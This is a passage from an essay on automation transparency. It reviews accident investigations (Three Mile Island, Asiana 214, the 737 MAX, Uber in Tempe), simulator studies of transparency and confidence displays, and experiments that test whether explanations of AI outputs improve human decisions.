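Another instrument then made the mistake harder to spot. No gauge showed the water level in the reactor, so operators inferred it from the level in the pressuriser, a connected tank that keeps the coolant under pressure. With the valve at the top of that tank open, steam forming in the reactor pushed water up into the tank, so its level rose while the reactor was losing water. The operators had learned in training never to let the tank fill completely, so within about five minutes they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost coolant. About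 half the core melted, although little radiation escaped the plant.

There were other signs of the leak. Under the plant's procedures, a temperature above 200°F in the valve's drain pipe meant that the valve was open, and the pipe reached 285°F. The operators discounted this because a slightly leaking valve had kept the pipe hot for some time. The gauges for the tank that collected the escaping coolant were on the back of the control panel. More than a hundred alarms went off in the first few minutes, and one shift supervisor testified that at least 52 were lit in the control room at all times.

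President Carter's commission of inquiry recommended instruments that show the actual position of valves and the full range of temperatures in the reactor, and clearer displays of the few measurements that matter most in an accident. It also criticised the operators' training, the utility's management and the attitudes of the nuclear regulator. A valve-position sensor would have corrected the operators' false belief about the valve, but it would have done little to help a crew used to working among dozens of lit alarms.

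### Asiana 214: nobody noticed the mode

On 6 July 2013 a Boeing 777 hit the seawall short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died. The official account is the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014).

The aircraft was too high on its approach, and the pilot flying wanted to descend faster. He selected an autopilot mode that takes the aircraft to a preset altitude. That altitude was above the aircraft, so it began to climb. He switched off the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The autothrottle normally moves those levers to keep a chosen speed, but pulling them back caused it to change to a mode called HOLD, in which it does not move the levers or control speed.

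The pilots' displays correctly showed the word HOLD in the row that lists the active modes, but none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change, a failure of mode awareness.

The crew nearly restored automatic speed control by accident. Each pilot has a switch for the flight director's guidance bars. The NTSB found that if both switches are off while the autopilot is off, the autothrottle goes back to controlling speed. A pilot seems very unlikely to work that out from the switches themselves. Some crews turned both off and then one back on, an informal practice that Boeing's 777 manuals did not mention. On this flight the two switches were never off at the same time. If they had been, even briefly, the engines would have sped up to hold the selected speed.

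The aircraft passed through the correct glidepath at about 500 feet with its engines at idle, descending at 1,200 feet a minute, a rate that would bring it to the ground in 25 seconds. The monitoring pilot called "speed" at 90 feet, when the aircraft was at 110 knots, below its target of 137, and added full thrust too late.

The NTSB attributed most of the probable cause to the crew, who mismanaged the descent, unintentionally switched off the automatic speed control, monitored the airspeed inadequately and abandoned the landing too late. The contributing factors it listed included the complexity of the autothrottle and flight director, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described inadequately. Christopher Hart, the board's acting chairman, said in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB* (2014) that the crew had relied on automated systems "without fully understanding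 how they interacted". According to GBH's *NTSB* (2014), Asiana argued that Boeing should have designed the autothrottle to maintain the proper speed even after a pilot put it in HOLD.

The NTSB issued 27 recommendations, 15 of them to the FAA and two to Boeing. They included better training and documentation on the 777's autothrottle, a review of how the aircraft's automation controls speed, research into warnings of low speed near the ground, and more manual flying for Asiana's pilots.

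Confusion about the mode explains why the pilots expected the automation to maintain their airspeed, but not why three of them failed to act on a working airspeed indicator. The NTSB was right to treat these as separate failures, because checking the airspeed could have saved the aircraft even if the crew had never heard of HOLD, and a crew that fully understood HOLD could still have crashed if they didn't check.

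### The 737 MAX: a function nobody had described

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were 737 MAX 8s, and on both, a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down.

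Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack. When the measured angle was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. Pilots could stop the movement with the trim switches on their control columns, which also moved the stabiliser, but MCAS started again five seconds later if its sensor still gave a high reading.

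On Lion Air 610, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the two pilots' displays disagreed about airspeed and altitude. Nothing in the cockpit named MCAS. The captain countered the nose-down movements more than twenty times while the first officer searched the handbook for the checklist on unreliable airspeed, which suggests they thought they had an instrument problem. The captain then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short, and the aircraft dived.

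*Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that investigators from Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (KNKT) listed nine contributing factors, with Boeing as the catalyst, and that the crash would not have happened without the others. The committee's presentation to victims' families also separated design errors from a lack of information on how to deal with failures, according to The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019). Separating the factors matters because the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

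Boeing's manuals did not describe MCAS, and the KNKT judged that this made it harder for crews to respond. KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) records that the same aircraft had the same fault the day before the accident. The crew that day had not heard of MCAS either, but with a third pilot helping in the cockpit, they switched off the electric power to the stabiliser, trimmed by hand and landed safely.

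The Ethiopian pilots were better informed, because Boeing had sent airlines a bulletin after the Lion Air crash describing the symptoms and the procedure. They cut power to the stabiliser, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast and was so far out of trim that they could not turn the manual wheel. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The NTSB and the BEA later objected that the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to the crew's handling, including engines left at take-off thrust. Another crew had recovered without knowing about MCAS at all. Two flights cannot settle how much documentation helps, but they do show that a paragraph in the manual would not have prevented both accidents.

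A missing alert probably contributed to the accident mainly by hindering maintenance. Boeing had intended every MAX to display a message when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but a software error limited the message to aircraft whose buyers had also paid for an optional angle-of-attack display. The KNKT mainly emphasised that the previous crew never saw the message and so could not report it. The crew also left the shaking column and the stabiliser procedure out of the maintenance log. The mechanics in Jakarta therefore had little information pointing to the faulty sensor, and they released the aircraft for its last flight.

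The evidence is clearest for the design fault, which allowed one wrong sensor reading to trigger MCAS, a powerful function, repeatedly. Boeing had considered this acceptable because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement and stop it, but it took little account of the shaking column and conflicting instruments they would face at the same time. The KNKT recommended that Boeing include MCAS in its manuals and training and design for a wider range of pilots. The NTSB asked regulators to make manufacturers test their assumptions about how pilots respond when several alerts occur at once.

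### Tempe: the label kept changing

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, and one operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's stored data.

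| Seconds before impact | Label given to the pedestrian | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
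| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It was also not designed to handle pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

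The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before the car hit her. Avoiding the collision now required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the limit Uber had set for automatic braking. In such cases the software was designed to hold off braking for one second, so that it could check for a false alarm or the operator could take over. It gave no alert when this second began. When the second ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, braking within the limit still could not prevent the crash, so the software sounded an alert and began slowing the car gradually instead of braking hard to soften the impact.

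The operator looked down towards the bottom of the centre console from about six seconds before impact until one second before it. She told investigators that her phone was in her bag and that she had been attending to the car's tablet. The tablet's log showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes, and her streaming account had been playing a television show for the whole trip. She was looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads.

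An alert at the start of the one-second delay would hardly have helped, because she looked up at about that time anyway and did not begin to steer until 0.02 seconds before impact. At 44.6 mph, an operator who reacted in 1.5 seconds and then braked as hard as police found the car and road allowed would have stopped in about 52 metres. The car covers that distance in 2.6 seconds, so she would have needed an alert at least that long before impact. The reaction time is an assumption, and someone watching television might be slower. The labels had begun changing more than two and a half seconds before that point, but she received no notice of it.

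The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the Tempe crash, and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It ruled out her knowledge of the system as a factor. She had three weeks of training and had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. An argument for explainability that cites the crash should include these findings.

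Uber made her inattention more likely and its consequences worse. About five months earlier, it had cut the crew from two operators to one, which let it run more cars. Managers seldom checked the video of operators, even though their checks had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy in under a year. Uber had no safety division and no manager responsible solely for the risks of road testing. The NTSB concluded that this inadequate safety culture contributed to the crash, along with the pedestrian's drug-impaired crossing and weak state oversight.

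The National Transportation Safety Board made six recommendations in its report on the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona. It called for mandatory safety assessments from companies that test automated vehicles on public roads, an application process for such testing in Arizona and other states, and a full safety management system at Uber. It did not recommend that Uber show operators how uncertain the software was.

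### Where the information got lost

It helps to trace how far the relevant information got toward the operator in each of these accidents. "Lack of transparency" describes them all, but an engineer could not have learned from that description what to change in any of them.

At Three Mile Island, no sensor directly measured the valve's position, so rearranging the display could not have shown it to the operators. On Asiana 214, the displays showed the autothrottle's mode, but the pilots did not take it in. Adding information to that display would probably not have helped, but an audible low-speed warning or an autothrottle with simpler rules might have saved the aircraft.

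The 737 MAX had both sensor readings on board, and comparing them would have exposed the fault, but MCAS did not compare them. Separately from any problem with the display, Boeing had decided to leave MCAS out of the manuals. In Tempe, the log contained the changing labels, but they did not amount to a warning on their own. Someone would have had to decide that several changes in a few seconds meant the software had failed to identify the object, and then decide how the car should respond.

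### How far accident reports can be trusted

Investigators know the outcome of an accident when they write their report, which exposes them to hindsight bias. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who learned the outcome rated it as more likely than those who did not, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. The bias affects accident reports because the relevant clue stands out only to someone who already knows it was relevant. The hot drain pipe at Three Mile Island looks like an obvious warning now, but the operators knew it had been hot for months.

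The table from Tempe has the same flaw. It follows only one of the objects the car was tracking, and a reader who knows that the object is a woman about to die finds the changing labels alarming. The visibility test after the crash is a milder example, because the police officer who drove the same car at 5 mph and could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away knew that she would be there. Investigators can reduce the bias by asking what people without that knowledge do in the same situation, as the BEA did when it collected other crews' encounters with unreliable airspeed.

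Selection is the more serious problem, because careful writing cannot fix it. Investigators study accidents, so their reports can show how often operators in accidents had misread the automation. A designer needs to know how much misreading raises the risk. Let *a* be the share of accidents in which the operator misread the automation, and *m* the share of all trips in which the operator did. Then

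risk with misreading ÷ risk without it = [*a* / (1 − *a*)] × [(1 − *m*) / *m*]

Suppose operators misread the automation in 80 per cent of accidents. If they misread it on 2 per cent of all trips, misreading multiplies the risk of an accident by 196. If they misread it on 80 per cent of all trips, misreading makes no difference to the risk. Accident reports can at best show how often misreading occurs in accidents, and they contain almost no information about how often it occurs across all trips.

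Some recoveries do become known. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor came from the same manufacturer as Three Mile Island's. The operators cut back the emergency pumps, as Three Mile Island's operators later did, but they found the open valve after about twenty minutes, and the reactor was at low power. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues that operators needed clearer instructions, but the warning had not reached Three Mile Island's operators by the time of the 1979 accident. The Lion Air crew who landed safely are known outside the airline mainly because the next crew crashed.

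The missing figure could have been calculated for Tempe, because Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Counting how often the labels switched back and forth on those trips, with nothing dangerous ahead, would show whether an alert based on those switches could have worked or would have sounded too often. Uber said it used the one-second delay because it was concerned about false alarms.

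### Would better engineering have been enough?

A sceptic could argue that an engineering fix would have prevented each of these accidents: a relief valve that closes, an autothrottle that never lets the speed fall so low, a function that checks both sensors, or a car that brakes. On this view, focusing on operators' understanding is a distraction, because the machine could have been safe regardless of what they knew.

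The objection is strongest for the 737 MAX. In its statement on the Lion Air report, Boeing said that MCAS would now turn on only if both sensors agreed, activate only once in response to a wrong reading, and never push harder than the pilots could counteract with the control column. With those changes, a single bad sensor could not have started the struggle against MCAS in which both crews lost control, and neither crew would have needed to diagnose anything.

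The evidence is nearly as strong for Tempe. The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with them switched on, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The warning came 2.5 seconds before impact and the brakes came on 1.4 seconds before. Without any action by the driver, the car missed her in 17 of the 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But a British test centre also found on a closed track that a standard car of the same model either avoided a dummy pedestrian or slowed sharply before hitting it.

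Three Mile Island is different because the operators had more than two hours, and they stopped the leak by closing a second valve in the same line once they thought of it. That meets Bainbridge's condition that operators have time to use what they understand. Asiana 214 falls between Three Mile Island and Tempe. A pilot had enough time to respond after looking at the airspeed, but not if he had to reason about modes.

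The engineering objection also depends on engineers knowing which fix is needed. At Three Mile Island, they had already responded to one stuck valve by adding the light that later misled the operators. A company that makes a person the last safeguard also has to give that person what the job requires. Uber had turned off the Volvo's automatic braking because the car's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. It relied on the operator instead, without telling her when the software was having trouble.

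Uber and Volvo solved both technical problems within nine months of the crash. Uber also removed the one-second delay and made the software keep an object's history when its label changed. In Uber's own simulation, the new version would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. When Uber's cars returned to public roads in December 2018, they drove at no more than 25 mph, with the Volvo's braking switched on and a second operator back in the passenger seat.

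## Simulator experiments on showing operators what the automation is doing and how sure it is

Nobody can rerun an accident with a better display, but in a simulator researchers can present operators with the same fault and vary how much information they get about the automation. If the researchers assign the displays at random, a difference in the results probably comes from the information.

A test of the ferry's autopilot might use thirty ship's officers. Each would sail several similar passages, half with the ordinary chart display and half with one that also shows the rudder angle and the reason for it. The order of the displays would vary between officers so that practice did not favour either one.

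To measure awareness, the researchers stop the simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask questions such as how far over the rudder is. They check the answers against the simulator's data because operators are poor judges of their own awareness. They usually measure workload with a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, on which people rate things like mental demand, effort and frustration. They also time how long people take to understand or respond to a situation. They can also count correct interventions, in which the operator overrules the automation when it is wrong and leaves it alone when it is right. That count is the measure closest to safety, but researchers can collect it only if they make the automation go wrong.

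### More automation, worse recovery

Much of this research began with the question of how much to automate. A medical system with a low degree of automation might only flag abnormal symptoms. One with a higher degree would also suggest a diagnosis, and one with a still higher degree would choose and give the treatment.

In 2020, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues argued in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that operators with a higher degree of automation (DOA) do worse when the automation fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Three of them had worked on a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. Degree of automation had an average rank correlation (on a scale from −1 to 1) of 0.51 with performance while the automation worked, and of −0.34 with performance after it broke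 down and people had to do the task by hand. The correlation with situation awareness was −0.29, which was barely statistically significant.

The second of these figures describes a trend with many exceptions. Recovery from a breakdown got worse with more automation in only five of the nine experiments that measured it. The effect looked much stronger in six experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action, with a correlation of −0.90 for recovery. But only two of those six measured recovery, so that figure is weakly supported.

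Most participants in earlier tests of the lumberjack model were students, and Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that the results would hold for professionals. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they tested the model with expert operators in a full-scope nuclear simulator, which reproduces a whole plant and its controls. The crews ran test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three degrees of automation. More automation improved the crews' awareness and did not make their handling of failures worse. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers" of complex systems.

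Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested the model, because a valve in the plant failed while the automated procedure system kept working. There is no obvious reason why a system that helps crews manage faults, and does not itself fail, would make them worse at managing faults. The study also had no measure of routine performance. In its awareness test, operators had to say how important a reading was, but during a failure it matters whether they know its current value. With eight crews in each condition, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

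Their point about the valve seems decisive. The operators' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop, but such ratings are a poor guide to awareness, and the argument is less convincing where it gives weight to them. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the 2014 analysis included few professionals doing realistic work, and they call the question open. They raised a deeper objection in an exchange with another researcher, David Kaber. They argued that complex plants differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable, so performance in them cannot be deduced from experiments, which would mean that more experiments with students could not settle the question.

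Driving research suggests that at least part of the lumberjack effect occurs because more automation leaves drivers free to look away from the road. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a meta-analysis, found that both kinds of automation reduced drivers' awareness compared with manual driving when drivers were also doing something else. Adaptive cruise control still requires the driver to watch the road, whereas a highly automated car does not. The evidence is less consistent for partially automated cars, which fall between the two. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that earlier studies disagreed even about whether partial automation changes mental workload.

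### What transparency does on average

Transparency may avoid this trade-off, because it keeps the automation while showing the operator what it is doing. A systematic search found 17 controlled experiments on transparency in safety-critical work, and their results overall favoured it. Awareness and performance tended to improve, without extra workload, when people responded to the automation's proposals or supervised an agent. This conclusion did not extend to people who only monitored the system, as the ferry officer was doing.

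Averages also hide cases in which more information worsened performance. In the five early studies that Bhaskara reviewed, showing operators an agent's reasoning generally improved their performance, but in two of the studies, adding another layer of information reduced it. Operators' response times and workload ratings hardly changed.

In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) examined experiments on the agent transparency model, which has three levels of information, and found the evidence for it unconvincing. Performance did not always rise from level to level as the model predicts, and the effects on workload were mostly weak. One experiment found several of the predicted gains in awareness, but they were small, and another found none. Like Bhaskara, they found that displays supposedly built on the same model had different contents,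 so a disappointing result could mean that the model is wrong or that the display did not follow it.

### Nuclear crews

The most realistic experiments come from nuclear power. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three studies with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator.

The first two experiments dealt with automation of individual components, such as controllers, protections and interlocks. An interlock blocks an action when conditions are wrong. It might stop a pump from starting while its supply tank is empty. An operator who cannot see the interlock sees only that the pump won't start. Making this local automation visible improved the crews' performance in both.

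In the third experiment, the automation carried out the steps of operating procedures itself, and separate displays showed the crew what it was doing, but the benefit did not appear. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution in applying the transparency principle to automation that acts as an agent.

The third experiment is the closest of the three to supervising an AI agent, and it is the only one in which transparency did not help. There are at least two possible reasons. One is that its automation is harder to follow. An interlock has few states, and once operators can see that it is blocking the pump, they know what to do next. Software that works through a procedure has a plan, a position in the plan and conditions for moving on. Another possible reason is that operators have to divide their attention between a dedicated display and the plant displays. The experiment changed both the automation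 and the way of showing it, so its result cannot separate these explanations.

Designers could instead hide the automation completely. In fields such as computer networking, technology is called "transparent" when it works so well that the user doesn't notice it. Skraaning and colleagues consider this a possible way to free up operators' capacity in nuclear plants, provided that the automation is fail-safe. They count MCAS on the 737 MAX as a deliberate design of this kind, though it relied on a single sensor and so was not fail-safe.

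### Navigators and a collision-avoidance system

*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 34 ship navigators. They interpreted the output of an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings in 16 traffic situations of varying complexity. The display had four levels of transparency, which differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

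Greater transparency improved the navigators' awareness without raising their workload. Complex traffic generally made the task harder whatever the display showed. The one exception was comprehension, where transparency cancelled out the effect of complexity, so navigators with more information understood the system's reasoning even in complex traffic.

Navigators took longer to work out what the system had decided and planned when the display also showed its reasoning. Van de Merwe and colleagues therefore warn developers to take care in time-critical uses.

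These results measure only how well the navigators understood the system. People who have seen the system's reasoning on a display should do better when researchers ask them about that reasoning. The navigators were interpreting the system and did not take control of the ship. Someone who understands why a system has chosen a bad course may be better able to reject it, or may find the reasons persuasive and accept it. Finding out which happens would require a trial in which the system is sometimes wrong and the navigator can overrule it.

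### Army pilots and a panel that explained itself

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, November 2025), from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, reported that transparent displays increased pilots' workload and made them worse at multitasking and monitoring. It recommended keeping automation opaque by default in demanding operations. A year earlier, *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), a literature review for the same laboratory, had recommended nearly the opposite, that the automation's actions be clearly explained, especially when control is transferred.

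The participants were 24 Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours. They used a desktop program, not a helicopter simulator, and had four simultaneous tasks: putting out warning lights, answering radio calls, keeping a drifting circle on a target and managing fuel in two tanks. The automation could take over any of these tasks when a model estimated that the pilot had too much to do, and give it back when the load fell.

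Each pilot did four ten-minute runs, two with an extra panel and two with it hidden. The panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the automation would act. It also let pilots adjust how the automation made its decisions, so the experiment tested information and some added control together. Separately, the researchers varied whether the automation suggested a handover, which the pilot could refuse, or imposed it.

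The averages below combine the suggested and imposed handovers. They come from the means in the report, with the performance scores reversed so that higher is better.

| Measure | Panel hidden | Panel shown | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload questionnaire after each run (0 to 100) | 61.4 | 61.0 | No |
| Workload rating during the run (1 to 10) | 5.2 | 5.3 | No |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 | Yes |
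| Monitoring of warning lights | 65.2 | 67.5 | Yes |
| Comprehension questions (0 to 1) | 0.78 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Projection questions (0 to 1) | 0.29 | 0.63 | Yes |

These figures do not support the headline. The pilots reported the same workload with and without the panel. With it, they were better at multitasking and monitoring and much better at predicting what would happen next, and only their comprehension was worse.

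The contradiction may come from how the researchers combined their data. Their "workload" measure mixed questionnaires and physiological readings with performance scores, which they reversed so that a higher number always meant more workload. They then tested a composite of all ten measures. That test can show that the two displays produced different results, but only the individual measures can show which display was better. If the researchers forgot the reversal when they read the individual performance scores, they would have mistaken better performance for worse.

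A reversal can't explain the projection result, because the researchers did not reverse the awareness scores. According to the text, hiding the panel improved projection, but the means show the opposite, and the study's conclusion at one point credits transparency with supporting projection. The error could be in the signs in the table of means rather than in the text. Until Vogl and colleagues clear this up, nobody should cite the study as evidence that transparency raises workload or base a cockpit design on its advice.

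The findings on handovers are more consistent. When pilots could refuse a handover, they scored 0.84 on comprehension, compared with 0.64 when the automation imposed it, and they did much better on the radio task. However, one comprehension question was about which tasks the automation had recently taken over, which is easier to answer for a pilot who operated the switches. Vogl and colleagues also conclude that choice improves trust, based mainly on pilots spending less time looking at tasks the automation was doing. That could reflect either well-placed trust or complacency, and the pilots' trust questionnaires showed no reliable difference.

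### Why the results disagree

In these experiments, "more transparency" meant showing operators very different kinds of information. The nuclear crews saw what a component's automation was doing, the navigators saw an agent's reasons and input data, and the Army pilots saw a machine's estimate of how busy they were. Only the first two kinds of information describe something the operator might need to correct. Seeing that the computer rates the current workload above its threshold helps a pilot understand the automation, but not the state of the fuel tanks.

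The amount of information and the time available to read it also matter. The navigators, whose task was to interpret the display, benefited from the extra reasoning. The Army pilots had four other tasks on the same screen. The same display can reduce work for a supervisor who would otherwise have to puzzle over the automation and add work for someone with no attention to spare. Questionnaires given after the run may miss this, since a person can feel equally busy with both displays but neglect different things.

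The biggest difference for safety is whether the automation failed. Theory predicts that most of the benefit of transparency will appear when automation fails. In the Army study, the researchers set the automation to perform at about 80 per cent on most tasks, so it made mistakes throughout, but it was equally reliable in every run. Neither the pilots nor the navigators faced a sudden drop in reliability.

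The participants' experience also affects the results. Experts already know much of what a transparent display could teach a novice, so experiments with students may exaggerate its value. But experts can probably make more use of details such as a valve position. *Novices as models of expert operators*, based on work at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's test facility, concludes that students can stand in for expert operators when the aim is to identify safety problems related to workload. This may not apply to experiments that test whether someone will notice a wrong diagnosis and overrule it, because that depends on knowing what the right diagnosis looks like.

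### Showing how sure the automation is

An operator who knows that a system is right 70 per cent of the time still does not know whether it is right now. Suppose a decision aid tells pilots where ice has formed on their aircraft, and half the cases are clear and half are ambiguous. The aid is right in 95 per cent of the clear cases and 45 per cent of the ambiguous ones, which makes 70 per cent overall. A pilot working alone is right in 60 per cent of both. A pilot who always follows the aid will be right 70 per cent of the time. If the aid also shows when it is unsure, the pilot can follow it in the clear cases and rely on her own judgement in the others:

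(95 + 60) / 2 = 77.5 per cent

The pilot and the aid together do better than either alone, although neither has improved individually. This gain occurs only if the displayed confidence is lower in the cases where the aid performs worse.

In 2006, John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested whether pilots handle icing better when they can see how confident a diagnostic aid is from moment to moment. Ice on the wings and ice on the tailplane can require nearly opposite responses, so a wrong diagnosis is dangerous. Two groups of 15 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator with the aid. One group knew only its overall reliability, while the other saw its confidence change during the flight. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. Those pilots were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they were better at judging the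 aid's accuracy.

This is some of the best evidence for confidence displays, because the participants were experienced pilots, the aid was sometimes wrong, and the outcome was whether the aircraft stalled. But the case is narrow, because the pilots had one question to answer, a few possible responses, and feedback from the aircraft about whether their response was working.

In a 2013 driving-simulator study, Johannes Beller and colleagues showed one group of drivers a symbol when the automation was uncertain. When the automation failed, those drivers had more time left before a collision than drivers without the symbol. In another simulator study that year, Tove Helldin and colleagues studied 59 drivers and found that those shown how well the car could drive itself took over faster when they needed to. These drivers also spent more time looking away from the road.

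The obvious drawback of a confidence display is that drivers look away. Helldin's drivers apparently treated it as permission to do something else, which is reasonable as long as the displayed confidence drops whenever the car is about to fail. Safety then depends partly on how accurately the automation estimates its own reliability. If the car fails while displayed confidence is high, a driver with the display may be worse off than one without it, because she has stopped watching.

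In the two driving studies, drivers who saw the automation's uncertainty trusted it more in Beller's experiment and less in Helldin's. These results don't necessarily conflict. If trust should match what the system can do, a rise or fall in average trust is a poor measure of whether a display works, and a better one is whether people take over at the right times.

Results are less encouraging for agents that propose whole plans. In one experiment that Bhaskara reviewed, operators' awareness improved when the display showed an agent's reasoning and predicted outcomes, but not when it also showed uncertainty. In another, trust rose only when the display included uncertainty, and in a third, showing uncertainty made the system seem harder to use. The contrast with the icing aid is plausible because a pilot who sees low confidence in a diagnosis of tailplane ice knows exactly what to doubt, while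 an operator who sees that a plan for several vehicles is uncertain still has to find out which part is doubtful and what to do instead.

A takeover warning solves this by giving the driver a single instruction. But it leaves out the early signs that a takeover might be needed, and the driver may need the extra seconds those signs would provide. The warning also has to be audible, because a driver who is looking down, like the operator in Tempe, would miss a symbol on the dashboard.

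### The failures a simulator can't reproduce

The hard part is carrying a simulator result over to ordinary work, where the automation hardly ever fails.

The Army pilots' runs total 16 hours. If a system failed once in every 1,000 hours of real use, an average of 0.016 failures would occur in an experiment of that length. Researchers therefore have to stage failures, and people who come to a laboratory to test a new system expect something to happen, unlike an officer on her four-hundredth quiet crossing.

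Participants are also hard to surprise twice, because after one failure they will be watching for the next. Twenty-four pilots therefore provide at most 24 first failures, or six for each of four combinations of display and handover. Adding more failures to each run produces more data, but only about people who are already suspicious of the automation.

It is hard to say which way this biases the results. Alert participants may need less help than a bored operator would, so an experiment could underestimate the value of a good display. They may also read a new panel more carefully than they would after a year of using it, which would make it look better than it is. Bainbridge's doubt about displays that nobody looks at concerns this second possibility, which an experiment lasting one afternoon can hardly address.

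Airlines and nuclear plants could run a more realistic experiment, because they already bring crews back to simulators for regular training. They could give crews different displays for some months of normal work and then introduce an unannounced automation failure in a routine simulator session. The crews would still know they were in a simulator, but they would have had the displays long enough to stop reading them.

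## Experiments that give people explanations of AI outputs

The displays in the simulator experiments mostly showed facts about a system, such as its plan or the state of a component. An explanation of an AI output also gives reasons for a conclusion, and people may accept the conclusion because the reasons sound good. Many experiments have tested whether explanations help people decide when to follow an AI system. In most, the participants were members of the public recruited online, but some recent ones involved doctors.

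Participants in these experiments all make the same kind of decision. Some work alone, some see the AI's answer, and some see the answer with an explanation, such as highlighted words in a text or a chart of the factors that most influenced it. The AI is wrong in some cases, often because the researchers planted the error. Researchers call accepting a wrong answer over-reliance and rejecting a correct one under-reliance. A good explanation should help people accept correct answers and reject wrong ones.

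A stricter design adds deliberately false explanations. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, doctors chose an insulin dose on their own, then with an AI's suggested dose, and then with reasons that the researchers had secretly scrambled. If doctors find scrambled reasons as helpful as real ones, they are not checking the reasons.

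### Why agreement can rise without better decisions

Suppose the ferry's image-recognition model labels 100 hazy patches of sea as "boat" or "no boat", and 75 of the labels are right. The officer makes the final decision, and because there are only two possible answers, she is right whenever she accepts a correct label or rejects a wrong one. The explanation highlights the part of the image that most influenced the label.

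| | Label only | Label and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels she accepts (out of 75) | 60 | 66 |
| Wrong labels she accepts (out of 25) | 10 | 16 |
| Her correct decisions (out of 100) | 60 + 15 = 75 | 66 + 9 = 75 |

With explanations, she agrees with the model 82 times instead of 70, and she would probably say that they helped. But her accuracy is the same, because she now accepts six more correct labels and six more wrong ones, and she has the final decision so that she can catch the wrong ones.

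More generally, if the AI is right in a share *p* of cases,

change in accuracy = *p* × (rise in acceptance of correct answers) − (1 − *p*) × (rise in acceptance of wrong answers)

In the table, acceptance rises by 8 percentage points for correct labels and by 24 points for wrong ones, so her accuracy changes by 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 24 = 0 points. If both rates had risen by 8 points, her accuracy would have risen by 4 points, even though she had become no better at telling correct labels from wrong ones. When an AI is usually right, anything that makes people more likely to accept its outputs will look useful. An experiment therefore needs to report results separately for cases where the AI is wrong.

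### The early experiments

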